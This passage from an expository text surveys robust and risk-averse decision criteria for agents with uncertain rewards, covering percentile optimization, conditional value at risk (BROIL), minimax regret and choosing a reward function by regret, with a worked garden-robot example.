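In Xu and Mannor's example, a machine becomes more expensive to run as it ages, by an uncertain amount, and the operator can replace it at a known price. Along the plotted frontier, full protection raises the cost under the best guess by about 12%, from 16.79 to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, from 29.28 to 25.68. They also drew 300 sets of running costs at random. Policies tuned to the best guess did well on average cost but badly on measures that gave more weight to large costs.

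If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise can depend on how the agent reached its current state. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem is then intractable in general.

### Percentiles

One far-fetched reward function can determine a worst-case policy. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, let the designer disregard a small share of the possibilities instead. She picks a probability ε, and the method finds the policy with the highest value y that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

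$$\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F},\;y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}\ge y)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Financiers call this quantity *value at risk*. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean **r̄** and covariance matrix Σ, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}}\; \bar{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{f} - z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{f}\big\|_2$$

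The norm is the standard deviation of the policy's value, and z is the number of standard deviations the designer wants as a margin. Suppose the flower penalty in the dry garden has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Crossing the bed then has a mean value of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. With ε = 5%, z is 1.645 and crossing scores 5.72, so the robot takes the path, which is worth 6.56. With ε = 25%, z is 0.674 and crossing scores 6.59, so the robot crosses.

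With only a few possible reward functions, the choice can change abruptly as ε changes. In the table of P, Q and S, a designer who sets ε at 0.2 can ignore r₂ and gets P, even if P were worth −1,000 under r₂. At ε = 0.1 she has to cover both reward functions and gets S, the maximin choice. No value of ε leads to Q.

Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach is neither fully Bayesian nor a source of bounds on performance. The general problem is also intractable, although some cases, such as normally distributed rewards, are easy, as Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) explain in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. They use a finite list of scenarios and mixed-integer programs. A percentile can still be useful in their application, stocking relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a famine, because it gives an aid agency a figure it can use directly,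 the smallest budget that covers expected costs with, for example, 95% probability.

### Averaging over the bad tail

*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst outcomes, so it also reflects how bad they are. For a level α, it averages over the worst 1 − α share of the probability. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the ordinary average in a method they call BROIL:

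$$\max_{\pi}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big)$$

R is a reward function drawn from the agent's posterior, ψ is the performance measure the designer picks, and σ is the point where the bad tail begins. The problem is linear in the visitation frequencies except for the max(0, ·), which standard linear-programming techniques can handle. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states on a laptop in a few hundred seconds.

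With λ = 0 and ψ as plain value, the choice among the same three policies depends on α. At α = 0.6, the worst 40% consists of r₂'s entire 20% and another 20% from r₁. P then scores (0 + 10)/2 = 5, Q scores 5.5 and S scores 5, so the designer gets Q. At α = 0.5 she gets P, and at α = 0.8 the tail contains only r₂ and she gets S. In effect, the method raises the probability of r₂ from 0.2 to 0.4 at α = 0.5, to 0.5 at α = 0.6 and to 1 at α = 0.8 before taking the average. Conditional value at risk is an expected value under a more pessimistic prior, in which no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α).

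Brown and colleagues also offer a version of ψ based on regret:

$$\psi(\pi,R)=\mathbf{R}\cdot\mathbf{f}^{\pi}-\mathbf{R}\cdot\mathbf{f}^{E}$$

Here **f**ᴱ are the demonstrator's visitation frequencies. A constant added to one of the reward functions cancels out, which removes the reference-point problem that inverse reward design had with maximin. But this measures regret relative to the demonstrator, not the best policy. A robot that exactly copies a mediocre demonstration therefore scores zero, although its ordinary regret may be large.

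The two versions of ψ can lead to different behaviour. In one test, a demonstrator walked to an exit over white squares only, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. With all the weight on the tail, the plain version took a short cut over one red square, because some plausible reward functions penalised white squares heavily too. The regret version avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had never stepped on red, and doing so would have made the robot do worse than the demonstrator under any reward function that penalised red heavily.

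In another test, a factory could replace ageing parts or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy optimized for the average never replaced a part. As Brown and colleagues shifted weight to the worst 1% of cases, the policy began to replace parts some of the time, and with all the weight there, it always replaced them in the oldest machines. They report that results in the worst cases improved a lot while the average got slightly worse, but they show this only as a plotted curve.

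### Learning with a cautious objective

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to agents that learn by trial and error, without a model of their environment. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates the policy's value under every sampled reward function and finds σ. It then multiplies the probability of each reward function by

$$\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ if the policy's value is at most }\sigma,\qquad \lambda\ \text{ otherwise}$$

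With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, reward functions under which the agent does badly get 21 times as much weight per unit of probability as those under which it does well.

In a navigation task, a robot could cut through a grey area that was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. Robots trained mostly for the average drove straight through, while those trained mostly for the tail took a longer way round. Training for the tail alone (λ = 0) produced a worse policy than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. An exact solver could not produce that result, since λ = 0 maximises the tail by definition. The researchers attribute it to unstable training.

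In another experiment, agents learned from a handful of human comparisons between demonstrations and were scored on what the humans had wanted. One baseline inferred the same kind of posterior over rewards but trained its agent to maximize the mean reward under that posterior.

| Task | Measure | Trained for the mean reward | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
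| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reaching with an arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reaching with an arm | Steps in an area of unknown value | 13.5 | 1.7 |

Caution does not appear to have reduced performance here, and in the rubbish task it improved performance a great deal. This is consistent with the frontier, which describes averages over the posterior, while the table reports performance on one true objective. After only three comparisons, the posterior mean was a poor guess at that objective. It assigned about as much reward to standing in the permitted area as to picking up rubbish, so the agent gained little by picking it up. The rubbish results are also for the best value of λ tried, which a designer could not have selected without access to the true objective. In the arm task, the difference at the target is small compared with the spread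 between test episodes, so only the reduction in risky steps is convincing.

### When the prior itself is doubtful

Percentiles and tail averages both need a prior. In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) protect against errors in the prior by considering every distribution within a distance θ of the estimated one. For the average, this amounts to subtracting θ times a norm of the visitation frequencies from the policy's expected value, and for a percentile, to using a stricter ε. Their model combines the average and a percentile, and in their experiments it outperformed BROIL on the mean and on the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. They prefer percentiles to tail averages when samples are few, because a few extreme draws can distort a tail average. In a small simulation with heavy-tailed rewards, percentiles identified the better of two actions more reliably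 than tail averages did.

For regret, the corresponding compromise is minimax expected regret, introduced earlier, over a set of priors 𝒫:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_i p_i\,\text{regret}_i(\pi)$$

In the table of P, Q and S, this rule has a sharp threshold at the least favourable prior, where the probability of r₁ is 4/7. If every probability of r₁ that the designer finds reasonable is above 4/7, the rule selects P. If her range includes 4/7, it selects the same mixture of P and Q as it would if she knew nothing about the probability. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9 she therefore loses no expected value, while with a range of 0.55 to 0.9 she loses 1.14 if the right probability is 0.8. She needs to know only whether her range includes 4/7, but a small change in the range can switch the policy from P to the mixture.

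Other researchers try to make the edge of the set less arbitrary. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use nested sets with a confidence level for each. For example, the garden's owner might be 50% confident that her flower penalty is between 1 and 2, and 95% confident that it is between 0 and 4. Halpern and Leung attach weights to the priors, which serves a similar purpose when evidence arrives. They also mention deleting any prior whose likelihood falls below a threshold, but the designer then has to choose the threshold.

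### Choosing a reward function by regret

All these compromises are ways of choosing a policy. A designer could also apply minimax regret to the problem that Singh and colleagues posed, where she chooses the agent's reward and the environment is uncertain. Let J(r, E) be the expected fitness of the agent with reward function r in environment E. Instead of maximising the average of J, she would solve

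$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\max_{E}\;\big[\,B(E)-J(r,E)\,\big]$$

where B(E) is a benchmark for each environment. The P, Q and S table can represent this problem if its rows are reward functions and its columns are environments. An entry is then the fitness that the agent achieves after learning with that reward in that environment. If 80% of gardens are of the first type, Singh and colleagues' definition selects reward function P, with an average of 8.

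The reward that minimizes the largest regret depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the score of the best *permitted reward* in each environment, which is 10 in the first and 5 in the second, the regrets are the same as before and the designer picks Q. The benchmark could also be the score of the best *possible policy*, which a limited agent may be unable to reach with any reward. Suppose that policy would score 10 in the first environment and 12 in the second. The largest regrets are then 12 for P, 8 for Q and 7 for S, so the designer picks S.

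The benchmarks differ by what the agent's limits cost in each environment:

$$B_{\text{policy}}(E)=B_{\text{reward}}(E)+g(E)$$

The gap g(E) is the loss that no permitted reward can remove. If it is the same in every environment, it raises all the regrets equally and doesn't affect the choice of reward. If it varies, the criterion gives the most weight to environments where the agent does badly under every permitted reward. For example, in a garden too large for any robot of this kind to learn in a summer, every reward might lead to a harvest of 0, while a perfect robot would harvest 20. Measured against the best policy, P, Q and S would then all have a maximum regret of 20, and the criterion would no longer distinguish between them. Regret-based training stagnated on unsolvable guessing mazes for a similar reason.

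The best permitted reward therefore seems the better benchmark for someone who can change only the reward. The best policy is more useful to someone deciding whether to build a better agent, although it is a harsh standard if it is chosen with the environment already known while the agent has to explore. Using the best permitted reward as the benchmark also has a weakness, because the choice again depends on the available options, here the permitted rewards.

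Singh and colleagues, Sorg, and Zheng and colleagues maximised an average, while regret-based methods for training agents optimise a policy for a given reward. Choosing the reward itself to minimise worst-case regret seems to be an open problem. The linear programs for minimax regret don't apply to it, because fitness is not linear in the agent's reward when the agent has to learn.

For small problems, though, a designer could fill in the table. Boxes has only six environments, and Singh and colleagues averaged their plotted results over 200 samples of them, or roughly 33 lifetimes per environment. Keeping the scores for each environment separate would have given them a column for each. Noise would matter more than it does for averages, because the benchmark in each column would be the highest of about 54,000 scores, which luck would inflate, and the designer would need fresh runs to correct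 it.

If the designer did solve the problem, the first bound would also apply here. Compared with Singh and colleagues' optimal reward, the minimax-regret reward would lose at most its maximum regret in average fitness.

### Which criterion suits which decision

A prior doesn't have to be exact to be useful. P has a higher expected value than the minimax-regret mixture whenever the true probability of r₁ is above 4/7, so a designer who estimates 0.8 can be too high by almost 0.23 before the mixture becomes the better choice. If her 0.8 comes from a survey of a thousand gardens, the standard error is about 0.013 and she should choose P. If it is a hunch about what a customer meant by "look after the flowers", the true figure could easily be 0.5, and the mixture's protection against the worst case is much easier to justify.

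Repetition favours expected value only if the unknown is drawn afresh each time. Suppose a firm sells a thousand robots that follow P, and each garden independently has a 20% chance of being the type where P loses 5. The average loss per garden will almost certainly be close to 1, compared with 2.14 for the mixture. But if the firm is unsure of its own objective, a single fact is true or false for all the robots. There is then a 20% chance that every one of them loses 5, and selling more robots doesn't spread the risk. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, makes a related point. Many runs average out the luck within each run, which leaves ignorance about the process itself as the main concern, and worst-case methods address that. (The thesis also withdraws an earlier claim that the step-by-step method of Rigter and colleagues for minimising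 regret is exact under certain assumptions.)

The loss also depends on whether the designer can correct a mistake. If she would notice within a tenth of the robot's working life that r₂ is right, and could then switch from P to S, she would lose about 0.5 instead of 5. Her average loss would be about 0.1, and it would be hard to find a better policy than P. Brown and colleagues contrast a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor with a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road. The vacuum cleaner can risk a mistake to learn how it should respond.

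Minimax regret does not by itself give permanent losses extra weight. In the table, S's regret of 5 from missing a large harvest counts the same as P's regret of 5 from producing nothing. If producing nothing means losing the garden for good, the designer has to include that in the values. If she sets P's value under r₂ to −100, the minimax-regret mixture uses P less than 2% of the time, and maximizing expected value also rules out P unless she is more than 97% sure of r₁.
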